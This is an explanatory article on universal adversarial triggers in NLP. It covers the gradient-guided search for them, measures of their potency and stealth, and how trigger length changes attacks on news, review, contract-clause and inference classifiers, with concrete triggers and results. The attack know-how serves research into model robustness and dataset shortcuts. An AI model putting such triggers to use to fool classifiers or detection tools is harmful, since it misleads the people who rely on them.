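# How the length of an adversarial trigger affects its strength and its stealth in NLP

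## What an adversarial trigger is and how its strength and stealth are measured

An adversarial trigger is a short sequence of tokens that, when added to the input of a natural language processing (NLP) model, makes it produce a wrong output or one the attacker chose. Tokens are the units of text a model processes, and can be words, parts of words or single characters, depending on the model. Triggers are one kind of adversarial attack, which uses inputs designed to make a machine-learning model fail. NLP researchers study triggers as a security problem and also use them to find shortcuts a model has learned from its training data.

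Most attacks on text alter one input at a time, swapping words or letters in a particular review or news story until the model gets it wrong. A universal trigger is one fixed sequence added to every input in a dataset. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term and a method for finding these triggers. The simplest example in the paper is an attack on a sentiment classifier, a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Adding "zoning tapping fiennes" to the start of every positive review cut the model's accuracy on those reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. None of the three words expresses an opinion, because the researchers excluded opinion words from the search to avoid degenerate solutions such as putting "amazing" in front of a negative review.

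Finding such a trigger requires access to a model's inner workings, but anyone who has the three words can paste them in. Triggers also often transfer, meaning that a trigger found on one model works against a different one. They exploit a finished model that nobody has tampered with, unlike backdoor triggers, which an attacker plants by poisoning the training data. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) examines this method, and *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists rare tokens and inserted sentences as possible backdoor triggers.

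Universal attacks began with images, where an attacker can change every pixel slightly and keep the change too faint to see. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) gives a popular limit of 10/255 of the brightness range per pixel. Length matters so much in text because an attacker can't make an added word faint, but can limit the number of tokens in the trigger, its length *m*.

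Every trigger length needs a unit, because experiments count length differently. Wallace and colleagues attacked one sentiment model with a single four-character "word", chosen character by character, and a text generator with six sub-word tokens. A length of four in one experiment can therefore be less text than a length of one in another.

### How the search works

An attacker starts with a model *f*, a set of inputs *D* and a target label *ỹ*, for instance "negative". Wallace and colleagues look for the trigger *t* that solves

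$$t^{*} = \arg\min_{t}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\mathcal{L}(\tilde{y},\, f(t; x))\big]$$

where *t; x* is the trigger followed by the input *x*, and the loss *L* measures how far the model's output lies from the target label. For classification the loss is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target. If a model gives "negative" a probability of 0.05 on a glowing review, the loss is about 3.0. If the trigger lifts that probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.1. The expectation sign means an average over all inputs, so a good universal trigger may still leave some individual reviews untouched.

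Working in parallel, Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also described a non-targeted version in *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*. It maximises the loss on the correct label, and any wrong label counts as a success.

Minimising this loss is awkward because tokens are discrete: there is no word one per cent of the way from "the" to "zoning". Trying everything is hopeless too, since a vocabulary of 20,000 words allows eight trillion three-word triggers. Wallace and colleagues use a gradient-guided search instead:

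1. Choose the trigger length *m*.
2. Fill the *m* places with a neutral token ("the" for word-based models, "a" for sub-word and character-based ones) and attach the result to the inputs.
3. Run the model on a batch of inputs and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each trigger token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model.
4. For each place, use the gradient to estimate how every other token in the vocabulary would change the loss, and keep the *k* most promising candidates.
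5. Run the model with those candidates, keep the sequence or sequences with the lowest actual loss, and go back to step 3 with a new batch until the trigger settles.

The estimate in step 4 comes from Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, who devised it mainly for swapping single characters. It treats the loss as if it were a straight line around the current token. Replacing the embedding *e* with another embedding *e′* then changes the loss by roughly

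$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx (e' - e)^{\top}\, \nabla_{e}\mathcal{L}$$

In an invented example where each embedding has only two numbers, the current token is at (1, 0) and the gradient there is (0.5, −0.2). Moving to a token at (0, 1) is a step of (−1, 1), so the estimated change in loss is −0.5 − 0.2 = −0.7, a large improvement for the attacker. Moving to a token at (2, 0) gives +0.5, so the search drops it. One forward and one backward pass give an estimate for every possible swap, whereas exact testing would need a separate run for each. The estimates are less accurate than exact testing because a swap is a long jump and the loss is not linear, so step 5 checks the remaining candidates against the real loss.

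In their search for sentiment triggers, Wallace and colleagues kept 20 candidates per position and carried forward only the best sequence. For question answering, they carried forward five sequences, which is beam search with a beam size of five. The wider beam made little difference in classification but a considerable one in question answering. Random restarts ended at similar losses, so several different triggers do about equally well on the same model. Behjati and colleagues instead moved each word's embedding along the gradient and then replaced it with the nearest real word's embedding.

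In both methods, the attacker sets the trigger length *m* before the search begins. The search never adds or deletes tokens, and the formula has no penalty for length. Comparing one-word and two-word triggers therefore requires two searches, which may find unrelated triggers. For a news classifier, Behjati and colleagues report "abandonware" as their one-word trigger and "stellarators, non-OS" as their two-word trigger. A difference in strength between two lengths therefore reflects both the added length and chance differences between the searches.

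### One sentence, two claims

Wallace and colleagues explain the choice of length in a single remark, that "longer triggers are more effective, while shorter triggers are more stealthy". This trade-off combines two separate claims, one about strength and one about stealth, and evidence for one does not support the other.

To test whether longer triggers are more effective, a researcher runs the same search at several lengths against the same model and counts the errors on inputs that the search never used. Wallace and colleagues did this for a sentiment classifier in an appendix. Stealth depends on who or what is checking the text, so testing whether shorter triggers are stealthier means showing triggers of different lengths to readers or detection software and counting how many go undetected. The paper by Wallace and colleagues contains no such count.

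A longer trigger could be better disguised than a shorter one if readers react more to broken grammar than to length, because an eight-word phrase has much more room for a subject and a verb than a two-word phrase. The second claim is therefore worth testing, even though it seems obvious that fewer odd words give a reader less to notice.

### Measuring potency

A trigger's strength is the damage it does. For classifiers, the usual measure is accuracy under attack, the share of inputs the model still classifies correctly with the trigger added, so a lower figure means a stronger trigger. Attack success rate is stricter because it counts only the inputs on which the model produces the attacker's chosen output. In their question-answering tests, Wallace and colleagues planted an answer inside the trigger and counted a success only when the model returned exactly that answer. Any other answer,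 even a wrong one, counted as a failed attack.

Zhang and colleagues describe two related measures from image research. The fooling ratio is the share of inputs whose prediction changes at all, and the targeted fooling ratio is the share that end up in the attacker's chosen class. Models that output a number, such as automatic essay graders, need another measure, the change in score.

All of these figures are more informative when measured on held-out data, meaning examples the attacker didn't use to find the trigger, because the search could pick words that happen to suit its own data. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2020) reports accuracy under attack on both the search data and held-out data. For triggers from the paper's own method, the two never differed by more than 2.5 percentage points.

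For a drop in accuracy to count as damage, the original label must also still be correct. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, put a hand-picked trigger, "bad bad bad", in front of positive reviews, and accuracy fell from 91.0% to 37.8%. That drop probably includes both errors and sensible responses to the negative words. Their search allows opinion words, unlike those of Wallace and colleagues and Song and colleagues, so their accuracies are not directly comparable even where the dataset and trigger length match.

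The lowest accuracy an attack can reach, or its floor, depends on the test. Arockiaraj and colleagues measure accuracy only on reviews of the class they are trying to flip, so if every positive review is classified as negative, accuracy is 0%. Behjati and colleagues measure it on a full test set of news stories in four equally common classes: world, sports, business, and science and technology. Their triggers caused nearly every story to be classified as science and technology. The stories that really were about science and technology still counted as correct, so accuracy stopped at 25%, which they call the minimum possible. With *K* balanced classes and a trigger that sends every input into one of them, the floor is 1/*K*, which is 50% for two classes and 20% for five. A trigger that sent each class to a different wrong class could go lower, but one fixed sequence of words tends to move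 all inputs toward the same class.

The same final accuracy can thus mean different things. Suppose one trigger lowers a classifier's accuracy from 86% to 30% in a test with a floor of 0%. It has removed 56 of the 86 points available, or 65%. If another trigger lowers accuracy from 93% to 30% in a test with a floor of 25%, it has removed 63 of 68 points, or 93%, and the attack is almost complete. The floor also limits what an experiment on length can detect. If three words already bring accuracy down to 25% in the second test, ten words will look no stronger because accuracy is already at the floor.

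### Measuring stealth

Stealth is how hard a trigger is for a person or an automatic filter to notice. Part of it is naturalness, or how closely the trigger resembles ordinary text. Researchers have not agreed on a single measure and use at least five.

Word frequency is the crudest measure of stealth. Song and colleagues counted how often the words of the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" occur in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard collection of film reviews. The average was 14, compared with 6,700 for words in ordinary reviews. A filter could use a gap that large to flag the trigger without analyzing grammar.

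Language-model loss takes word order into account. A language model such as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it, and the loss is the average surprise per token:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was on average as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Because perplexity is the exponential of the model's loss, adding 2 to the loss multiplies perplexity by more than seven. Arockiaraj and colleagues included perplexity in their search for triggers, to favour those that read like phrases. Their classifier's loss ranged from 0 to 5 and perplexity from 0 to 100,000, so they had to multiply perplexity by 0.00005 to combine the two in one formula. They also accepted only triggers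 with common part-of-speech patterns, such as adverb, adjective, noun.

Song and colleagues used two commercial grammar checkers, Scribens and Chegg Writing, to count errors in triggers produced by the method of Wallace and colleagues. For sentiment triggers, Scribens found about 16 errors per 100 words and Chegg Writing found 28. For triggers against a model of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the counts were 4 and 21. Since two checkers can differ fivefold on the same text, an error count is hard to interpret unless the checker is named.

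Where people read the text, human judgement is the closest measure of stealth, but it needs a baseline because people also distrust genuine writing. Song and colleagues showed crowdworkers 675 texts, a third of them untouched, and collected five opinions on each. Raters called 83% of the untouched texts natural, 44% of those carrying one of the study's own triggers, and 23% of those carrying a trigger from the older method. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people about attacks that replace words in a text. Participants suspected that a computer was involved in 60% of the altered texts and 21% of the originals, so an attack that drew suspicion 21% of the time would be as stealthy as ordinary prose.

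The fifth measure is the share of the input that the attack takes up. Ebrahimi and colleagues, for example, let their attack change at most 10% of a document's characters. For a trigger, the share is *m* divided by the length of the whole text, trigger included. A three-word trigger makes up 15% of the text when added to a 17-word review, but only 1% when added to a 297-word article. The same trigger can therefore be obvious in a dataset of short texts and easy to miss in a dataset of long ones.

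Some studies report several of these together. *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (2021) uses the share of modified words, a grammar checker, GPT-2 perplexity and human ratings of naturalness. That is sensible, because the measures can disagree. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, give an example with three short sentences:

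| Sentence | GPT-2 perplexity |
|---|---|
| This film is good | 136.60 |
| This film is bad | 237.38 |
| This film is goodd | 1044.97 |

A reader would dismiss "goodd" as a typo, and it keeps the meaning. It is also the smallest possible edit by share of characters changed, yet it has by far the highest perplexity of the three. The sentence that says the opposite of the original scores much lower. Abad Rocamora and colleagues advise against using perplexity to judge whether people would notice an attack, though it remains relevant where the only check is a filter that computes it.

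Grammar checkers' results also differ from people's judgments. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, the checker LanguageTool found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, while participants who saw each altered text beside its original reported new errors in 40.6%.

Automatic scores and human ratings also differ for triggers themselves. The triggers that Song and colleagues generated against the inference model had a lower GPT-2 loss than the genuine sentences, so by that measure they were more natural than human writing. But across the whole study, raters accepted only 44% of the attacked texts. One likely reason is that GPT-2 scored the trigger alone, whereas the raters saw it at the start of an unrelated text.

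The choice of measure also partly determines whether short triggers count as stealthy. Word frequency, language-model loss and errors per word are averages, so ten nonsense words score about the same as three equally nonsensical ones. The trigger's share of the input rises with every added token, so on that measure the shorter of two triggers in the same text is always stealthier. Dyrmishi and colleagues provide partial evidence on whether human readers respond to the averages or the share. They found that participants suspected a text more often when an attack had altered a larger share of its words, but they did not find that participants became better at picking out which words had changed. Their attacks replaced words in texts of at most 50 words, and they caution that people may perceive inserted words differently.

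## News, reviews and contract clauses: classifiers attacked with one to ten words

To test the claim that longer triggers do more damage, Behjati and colleagues attacked a classifier that sorts news stories by topic. The classifier is an LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older kind of neural network that reads a text word by word and updates a running summary. It learned from AG News, a collection of stories in four categories. The researchers added one to ten words to the start of each of 7,600 test stories and counted how many the model still classified correctly.

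The projection search behind the news results, which moves to the nearest real word, is cruder than Wallace and colleagues' gradient approximation because it never compares candidates by their actual loss. Wallace and colleagues also tried a projection search and found that it converged more slowly. Arockiaraj and colleagues ran a similar nearest-neighbour search for three-word triggers on film reviews. With the trigger it found, the classifier still labelled 68.0% of positive reviews correctly, compared with 8.6% for the trigger from the gradient approximation. The news results may therefore understate how effective a short trigger can be.

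| Words added at the start | LSTM accuracy on AG News | Points lost per added word | Points left above the 25% floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.42% | – | 68.42 |
| 1 | 49.72% | 43.70 | 24.72 |
| 2 | 30.05% | 19.67 | 5.05 |
| 3 | 25.35% | 4.70 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 25.30% | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 25.84% | −0.54 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 25.01% | 0.17 | 0.01 |

The first word causes most of the drop in accuracy, and words after the third add almost nothing. The last column suggests that this is because little accuracy was left to lose, not because later words are weaker. The first word removed 64% of the accuracy that could be lost, the second removed 80% of what remained, and the third removed 93% of what remained after that. By then the classifier was putting nearly every story in the science and technology category, so the fourth word could lower accuracy by only another third of a point. The five-word trigger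 did slightly worse than the four-word one, by about 41 stories, but this difference means little because Behjati and colleagues give one result per length and no spread across repeated searches.

They found a similar curve on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank with five sentiment classes, where they put the floor at 20%. Accuracy fell from 91.6% to 44.6% with one word, 28.4% with two, 23.3% with three and 21.1% with five. Each of the first three words removed between 61% and 66% of the accuracy that remained above the floor. The starting accuracy is oddly high, since classifiers usually get little more than half of these five-way labels right, so this curve deserves less weight than the one for news.

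Length alone explains very little of the damage. When Behjati and colleagues put five randomly chosen words in front of the news stories, accuracy dropped by only 5%. Their search instead found words tied to a topic, and the ten-word trigger includes "exobiology", "astrobiology" and "tech". Because they did not ban such words, their curve partly shows how few science words it takes to outweigh a whole story about football or interest rates.

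A trigger's strength also depends on its target class. In the experiments above, any wrong answer counted, and the search converged on science and technology without being directed there. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, accuracy usually fell more slowly as words were added. Triggers aimed at sports left accuracy at 79.2% with one word, 69.2% with three, 46.0% with five and 38.0% with ten. Two words aimed at science and technology lowered accuracy more than ten aimed at sports, to 28.1%. Ten-word triggers aimed at world news and business lowered it to 31.8% and 27.3%. Behjati and colleagues suggest that technical terms are powerful because they rarely appear in the other categories.

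These targeted attacks also show roughly how much the search depends on luck. When the search targeted science and technology, the best single word it found left accuracy at 55.7%. The untargeted search found "abandonware", which pushes stories into the same category and leaves accuracy at 49.7%. That word was also available to the targeted search, which missed it. A six-point difference between two trigger lengths could therefore come from the search alone.

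### Position and architecture

The steep first step in the news curve was measured on one model, with the trigger in one position. Behjati and colleagues also tried the attack with the trigger in the middle or at the end of each story, and on two variants of the model. One variant, the bidirectional LSTM, reads the text in both directions. The other, the mean-LSTM, averages its state over all the words, while the ordinary LSTM uses only its state at the last word.

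| Model and position | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words | 5 words | 10 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, start | 49.72% | 30.05% | 25.35% | 25.30% | 25.84% | 25.01% |
| LSTM, end | 88.72% | 66.13% | 45.89% | 35.26% | 27.07% | 25.07% |
| LSTM, middle | 92% | 66.4% | 51.01% | 29.1% | 29% | 25.01% |
| Mean-LSTM, start | 87.92% | – | 25.23% | – | 25.00% | – |
| Bidirectional LSTM, start | 89.07% | – | 28.53% | – | 25.01% | – |
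| Bidirectional LSTM, end | 81.92% | – | 34.36% | – | 25.69% | – |

One word at the start of the text lowers the bidirectional LSTM's accuracy only from 93.23% to 89.07%, but three words make it fail. The ordinary LSTM responds similarly when the trigger is in the middle. The first word lowers its accuracy by less than 1.5 points and the second by 26, but accuracy gets close to its lowest level only with the fourth. In these conditions, a single word is too weak to change most predictions, and the effect of each added word grows before it shrinks. A test that used only one-word triggers would therefore make the bidirectional model look robust, while five-word triggers alone would show almost no difference between the models.

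On the ordinary LSTM, position can matter more than length. Two words at the start do more damage than four at the end, and one word at the start does nearly as much as three at the end. This is a little surprising, because the model classifies from its final state, which the words at the end are the last to affect. Behjati and colleagues infer that the model relies more on the beginning. On the bidirectional model, the end is the better position for one word and the start for three. The advantage of a good position shrinks as triggers get longer. With ten words, all three positions bring the ordinary LSTM to 25%.

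### Film reviews, where accuracy keeps falling

Wallace and colleagues varied the length of their trigger in an attack on positive film reviews, also against a bidirectional LSTM. Accuracy on those reviews was 86.2% with no trigger, 46% with one word, 29.1% with three and 13% with ten. The paper's main text describes a model that uses word2vec embeddings, but its appendix says the model in the length experiment used GloVe embeddings instead, so the four figures may not all come from the same model.

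Here accuracy keeps falling well below the level where the news curve flattened, because the test contains only positive reviews and accuracy can therefore drop to 0%. It is still 13% with the ten-word trigger. Trigger length would have seemed to matter much less if the test had contained equal numbers of positive and negative reviews and the triggers had left every negative review correctly classified. Accuracy would then have been 73% with one word, 65% with three and 57% with ten, approaching a floor of 50%.

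Adding words brings diminishing returns in this experiment. The first word lowered accuracy by 40 points, the next two by about 8.5 points each, and the seven after that by about 2.3 points each. Accuracy approaching zero can't explain this, because the share of remaining accuracy that each word removed also fell, from 47% for the first word to about 11% for each of the last seven. On the news classifier, by contrast, each of the first three words removed a larger share than the one before.

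The two experiments allowed different vocabulary. Wallace and colleagues barred opinion words, so their search had to use words only indirectly linked to bad reviews. Arockiaraj and colleagues allowed opinion words on the same dataset, and the trigger "sucks lifeless lifeless" cut accuracy on positive reviews from 91.0% to 8.6%. Those three words did more damage than the ten-word trigger of Wallace and colleagues. Some of that damage is a reasonable response to hostile words, but the comparison shows that limits on a trigger's vocabulary can matter more than seven extra words.

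The search sometimes repeats a word instead of adding a new one. Wallace and colleagues searched for a trigger that would make negative reviews look positive and found the three-word sequence "comedy comedy blutarsky", which cut accuracy from 86.6% to 23.6%.

A made-up four-character word cut a character-based sentiment model's accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%. One real word cut the word-based model's accuracy to a similar level, 46%.

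### Unfair clauses in terms of service

There is little reason to fool a classifier of news stories or film reviews, but a company might want an unfair contract clause to get past software that warns consumers. In *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection*, Xu, Broda and colleagues (2022) tested this case on 100 terms-of-service contracts in which legal experts had labelled each clause as fair or unfair. They attacked LEGAL-BERT, which they had trained further to detect unfair clauses. LEGAL-BERT is a transformer, the type of network used in today's language models. It relates every token in a text to every other token instead of relying on a running summary.

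The researchers tried triggers of three, five and eight tokens at the start, middle and end of each unfair clause. They searched for triggers on one group of contracts and tested them on another. They repeated each search with whole words only, because the unrestricted search often picked word fragments and special tokens that stand out to a reader. The table gives the share of unfair clauses that the model still detected with a trigger added. Without a trigger, it detected 80.1%. In each cell, the first figure is for triggers built from any tokens and the second is for whole words only.

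| Position | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 8 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 56.7% / 58.4% | 31.4% / 37.1% | 12.8% / 13.9% |
| Middle | 59.9% / 60.8% | 43.6% / 46.6% | 16.9% / 19.7% |
| End | 60.2% / 62.9% | 43.1% / 48.1% | 19.2% / 22.6% |

The paper first reports 80.1% as the model's F1 score on unfair clauses, a measure that reflects both missed clauses and false alarms, and later reports the same number as accuracy. The scores under attack could be either F1 or accuracy, but the comparison between trigger lengths holds in both cases.

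The effect of adding tokens shows no sign of flattening early, unlike on the news classifier. Averaged over the six conditions, the first three tokens lowered the figure by about 7 points each, the next two by about 9 each and the last three by about 8 each. Eight tokens still left it above 0%, so a longer trigger might have done more. The effect also didn't flatten early in the opposite direction, when the researchers made fair clauses look unfair with whole-word triggers at the start. The figure fell from 97.7% to 69.8% with three tokens, 47.6% with five and 9.0% with eight.

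Position mattered less than it did for the LSTM. The start was the best place at every length, but its advantage over the end was never more than 12 points, compared with 39 points for a single word on the LSTM. A longer trigger in the worst place always beat a shorter one in the best place.

Xu and colleagues also built an eight-word trigger without any search, using words that the training data associates most strongly with fair clauses, such as "payment" and "license". It brought the figure down to around 60%, about the same as a three-token trigger found by search. An attacker who has seen only the training data can thus partly make up for the lack of access to the model by using a longer trigger, in this case nearly three times as long.

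This study also tested the claim about stealth on people, which is rare in length experiments. Nineteen participants saw four sentences at a time from a contract and tried to pick the one that someone had modified. They generally found longer triggers more often, as the rule predicts, but their response times showed no trend with length. On average, they were 21% more accurate and 19% faster at finding unrestricted triggers than whole-word ones. They caught each trigger that contained a special token or an odd word fragment more than 90% of the time, including two that had only three tokens. The sample was small and came from the researchers' own circle, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, an attacker with eight tokens loses only 1 to 3 points of strength by using whole words, which looks like a small sacrifice for a less noticeable trigger.

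### Do the LSTM curves carry over to transformers?

Xu and colleagues attacked one model, LEGAL-BERT, on one task, and did not try triggers of one or two tokens. In *Layerwise universal adversarial attack on NLP models*, Tsymboi, Malaev and colleagues (2023) tested triggers of one to six tokens on the transformers BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. They compared a new search, which looks for tokens that disturb a model's inner layers, with the search of Wallace and colleagues, adapted to work without correct labels. The two searches did about equally well on the models they attacked directly.

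The researchers report the share of predictions that the trigger changes, so higher figures mean stronger triggers. The table shows results for the adapted Wallace search on two tasks: classifying sentiment in film reviews (SST-2) and deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC).

| Task and model | 1 token | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, BERT | 29.7% | 42.1% | 42.1% | 42.1% | 50.6% | 50.8% |
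| Sentiment, RoBERTa | 28.4% | 34.7% | 43.9% | 49.9% | 49.9% | 49.9% |
| Sentiment, ALBERT | 21.0% | 34.8% | 45.5% | 47.9% | 50.6% | 50.6% |
| Paraphrase, BERT | 15.4% | 64.6% | 70.6% | 70.7% | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Paraphrase, RoBERTa | 4.2% | 35.5% | 67.8% | 69.4% | 69.4% | 69.5% |
| Paraphrase, ALBERT | 11.4% | 27.6% | 47.9% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 67.6% |

These figures cannot fall from left to right, because each one is the best result for any trigger up to that length. Tsymboi and colleagues reported them this way because shorter triggers sometimes beat longer ones. For example, on a task that involves comparing the meaning of two sentences, the two-token trigger "neither nor" changed 38.4% of BERT's predictions, while a four-token trigger changed 35.0%. The rise would look less steady if the table gave a separate result for each length.

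Tsymboi and colleagues say that the attack levels off at five or six tokens and that longer triggers would hardly help. But the measure has a limit on these two tasks, like the floor in the news experiment. About half of the film reviews are positive, so a trigger that forces every review into one class changes about half of the predictions, and all three models end up near 50%. Roughly two thirds of the pairs in the paraphrase data are real paraphrases, which puts the limit close to the 70% where BERT and RoBERTa stop. Longer triggers could not have scored much higher on either task, even if they were stronger.

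Longer triggers generally do more damage to transformers too, but the first word does not reliably have the large effect it has on the ordinary LSTM. RoBERTa on paraphrases behaves more like the bidirectional LSTM, with one token changing 4.2% of predictions and three changing 67.8%. LEGAL-BERT loses accuracy at a nearly steady rate up to eight tokens.

Other experiments held length fixed and changed the model. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts*, Li, Liu and colleagues used the search method of Wallace and colleagues to find three-word triggers that push AG News stories into the business category. The attack succeeded on every story against a convolutional network, which looks for short word patterns, but on only 30% against an LSTM and 2% against a small network built on self-attention, the mechanism that transformers use.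 However, it succeeded every time against the same type of self-attention network when Li and colleagues gave it pretrained GloVe embeddings and tested it on film reviews, so self-attention does not make a model safe in general.

Model size can matter just as much. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) turned language models of many sizes into classifiers and attacked them by adding ten tokens to the end of the text. They tailored the tokens to each input, which gives an attacker an advantage over using a universal trigger. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against a model with 7.6 million parameters but less than 20% of the time against one with about 12 billion. Larger models were not reliably safer on other tasks, and in spam detection some were easier to fool than smaller ones. The success rate also rose smoothly as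 the attacker used more computation, with the number of tokens unchanged.

In the most recent of these experiments, the search determines the trigger's length. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) attacks Jev, a commercial language model that returns the probability of each possible answer and writes no text. The search limits a suffix to 32 tokens, applies a small penalty for each token and finally deletes words the attack doesn't need. It cannot use words that name the subject in question, which rules out the kind of topic word that worked against the news LSTM. The resulting suffixes had 10 to 27 tokens and changed Jev's answer on 43% of 264 unseen documents across nine datasets, while a neutral note changed none.

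The model was vulnerable on AG News, but the search on news stories failed to find an effective suffix within the 32-token limit. The suffix it found flipped only 10% of documents, while one that Liu and colleagues had found on full-length scientific papers, under the same limit, flipped at least 90% of the AG News documents they tried it on. The 10% figure is therefore not evidence that the model was more resistant than an LSTM that three words could fool.

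## Natural language inference: when one word is enough

A one-word trigger can remove almost all of a natural language inference model's accuracy, whereas it left the classifiers of news stories and film reviews with a good part of theirs. A model for this task receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The right answer is "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" if it could be either.

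The trigger experiments on this task use the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a set of 570,152 sentence pairs that Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) describe in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. The premises are photo captions. About 2,500 online workers read these captions without seeing the photos and wrote three hypotheses for each, one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions suggested "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". The three labels are therefore about equally common. The hypotheses average 8.3 tokens, so one added word makes up about 11% of the resulting text and eight added words make up about half.

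Wallace and colleagues put a single word in front of the hypothesis and left the premise unchanged. They ran a separate search for each true label and measured accuracy only on pairs with that label, so accuracy could fall to 0%. The search used two models at once. The Enhanced Sequential Inference Model (ESIM) encodes both sentences with LSTMs and compares them, while the Decomposable Attention model (DA) matches their words and makes little use of word order. The search did not use the third model, a version of DA with ELMo embeddings, which depend on a word's context. The table gives results on held-out data for some of the words they found.

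| True label | Word added | ESIM | DA | DA with ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | none | 89.49% | 89.46% | 90.88% |
| Entailment | nobody | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.50% |
| Entailment | championship | 0.83% | 0.06% | 0.77% |
| Neutral | none | 84.62% | 79.71% | 83.04% |
| Neutral | nobody | 0.53% | 8.45% | 13.61% |
| Contradiction | none | 86.31% | 84.80% | 85.17% |
| Contradiction | joyously | 73.31% | 70.93% | 60.67% |
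| Contradiction | impress | 80.44% | 63.79% | 70.56% |

Adding "nobody" in front reduced ESIM's accuracy on entailment pairs to about one in 3,300. On contradiction pairs, the most effective single word still left its accuracy at 73.31%.

Some of the errors that "nobody" causes may come from a reasonable reading of the text. A person who saw "nobody a woman makes a purchase from a vendor outside" might also take the first word as a clumsy negation and answer "contradiction". That explanation doesn't apply to "championship", which negates nothing but causes almost as many errors.

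### Words that give the label away

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues found the weakness that these words exploit, a year before the first universal triggers appeared. Workers who had to write hundreds of captions relied on habits. To make a false caption, they negated the original or said that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. Because many photos showed dogs, they also wrote about cats. To make a true caption, they replaced "dog" with "animal" and "beach" with "outdoors". To make a caption that might be true, they added a purpose or an adjective such as "tall" or "sad". The instructions probably encouraged some of this, since their example included "animals outdoors".

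Gururangan and colleagues measured how closely a word goes with a label by pointwise mutual information (PMI):

$$\text{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{class}) = \log \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{class})}{p(\text{word})\, p(\text{class})} = \log \frac{p(\text{class} \mid \text{word})}{p(\text{class})}$$

The second form is easier to read. It compares how common the label is among hypotheses containing the word with how common it is overall. A PMI of zero means that the word carries no information about the label. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, provides counts for two-word phrases in SNLI's training data, which make a convenient example. Since a third of all pairs are contradictions, the PMI of each phrase with that label is the natural logarithm of three times its share:

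| Phrase | Share of its uses that are in contradictions | PMI with contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| nobody is | 100% | ln 3.00 = 1.10 |
| is sleeping | 86% | ln 2.58 = 0.95 |
| the man | 38% | ln 1.14 = 0.13 |

"Nobody is" occurs 1,784 times, always in a contradiction, so its PMI is 1.10, the highest possible with three equally common labels. A phrase that occurred only five times, always in contradictions, would also get 1.10, though that might be chance. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to each phrase's count for every label before calculating PMI. The rare phrase then has 105 of 305 counts in contradictions and a PMI of only 0.03, while "nobody is" has 1,884 of 2,084 and a PMI of 1.00.

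Even "nobody is" appears in only about 1% of contradictory hypotheses. The workers' habits varied, and no single word reveals the labels of many pairs, but together such words reveal most of them. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, so it could not judge whether a hypothesis followed from its premise. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. Full inference models seem to use the same shortcut. ESIM scored 92.6% on the pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 71.3% on the rest.

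A trigger puts a signal that is rare in the training data into every input. Wallace and colleagues ranked all the words in SNLI by PMI with each label and checked where their triggers ranked. The ten words that push predictions toward contradiction have an average percentile of 99.4, with "nobody" at the top. The ten for neutral average 89.9. The ten for entailment average only 76.3 and include "conspicuous", which ranks in the bottom quarter.

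Wallace and colleagues also chose triggers without a search, by taking words with very high PMI for contradiction. Adding "no" cut DA's accuracy on entailment pairs to 2.26%, "naked" to 3.77% and "tv" to 1.45%. An attacker who can count words in the training data therefore hardly needs access to the model.

An attacker with access to the model hardly needs the data either. In *MINIMAL*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) used gradients to turn rows of "the" into nonsense that ESIM confidently assigned to one label. They then searched for triggers on 400 of these artificial texts instead of thousands of real pairs. They found "nobody" again, which cut accuracy on entailment pairs to 0.06%. When they generated only hypotheses, they found "monkeys", "zebras" and "cats", each of which cut accuracy to below 1%.

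Newer datasets may have the same problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers given only the hypothesis also do well on inference data written by language models. Classifiers trained on one language model's data did much better on data from other language models than on SNLI, so different models may produce similar patterns, as the human workers did.

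### Why contradictions hold out

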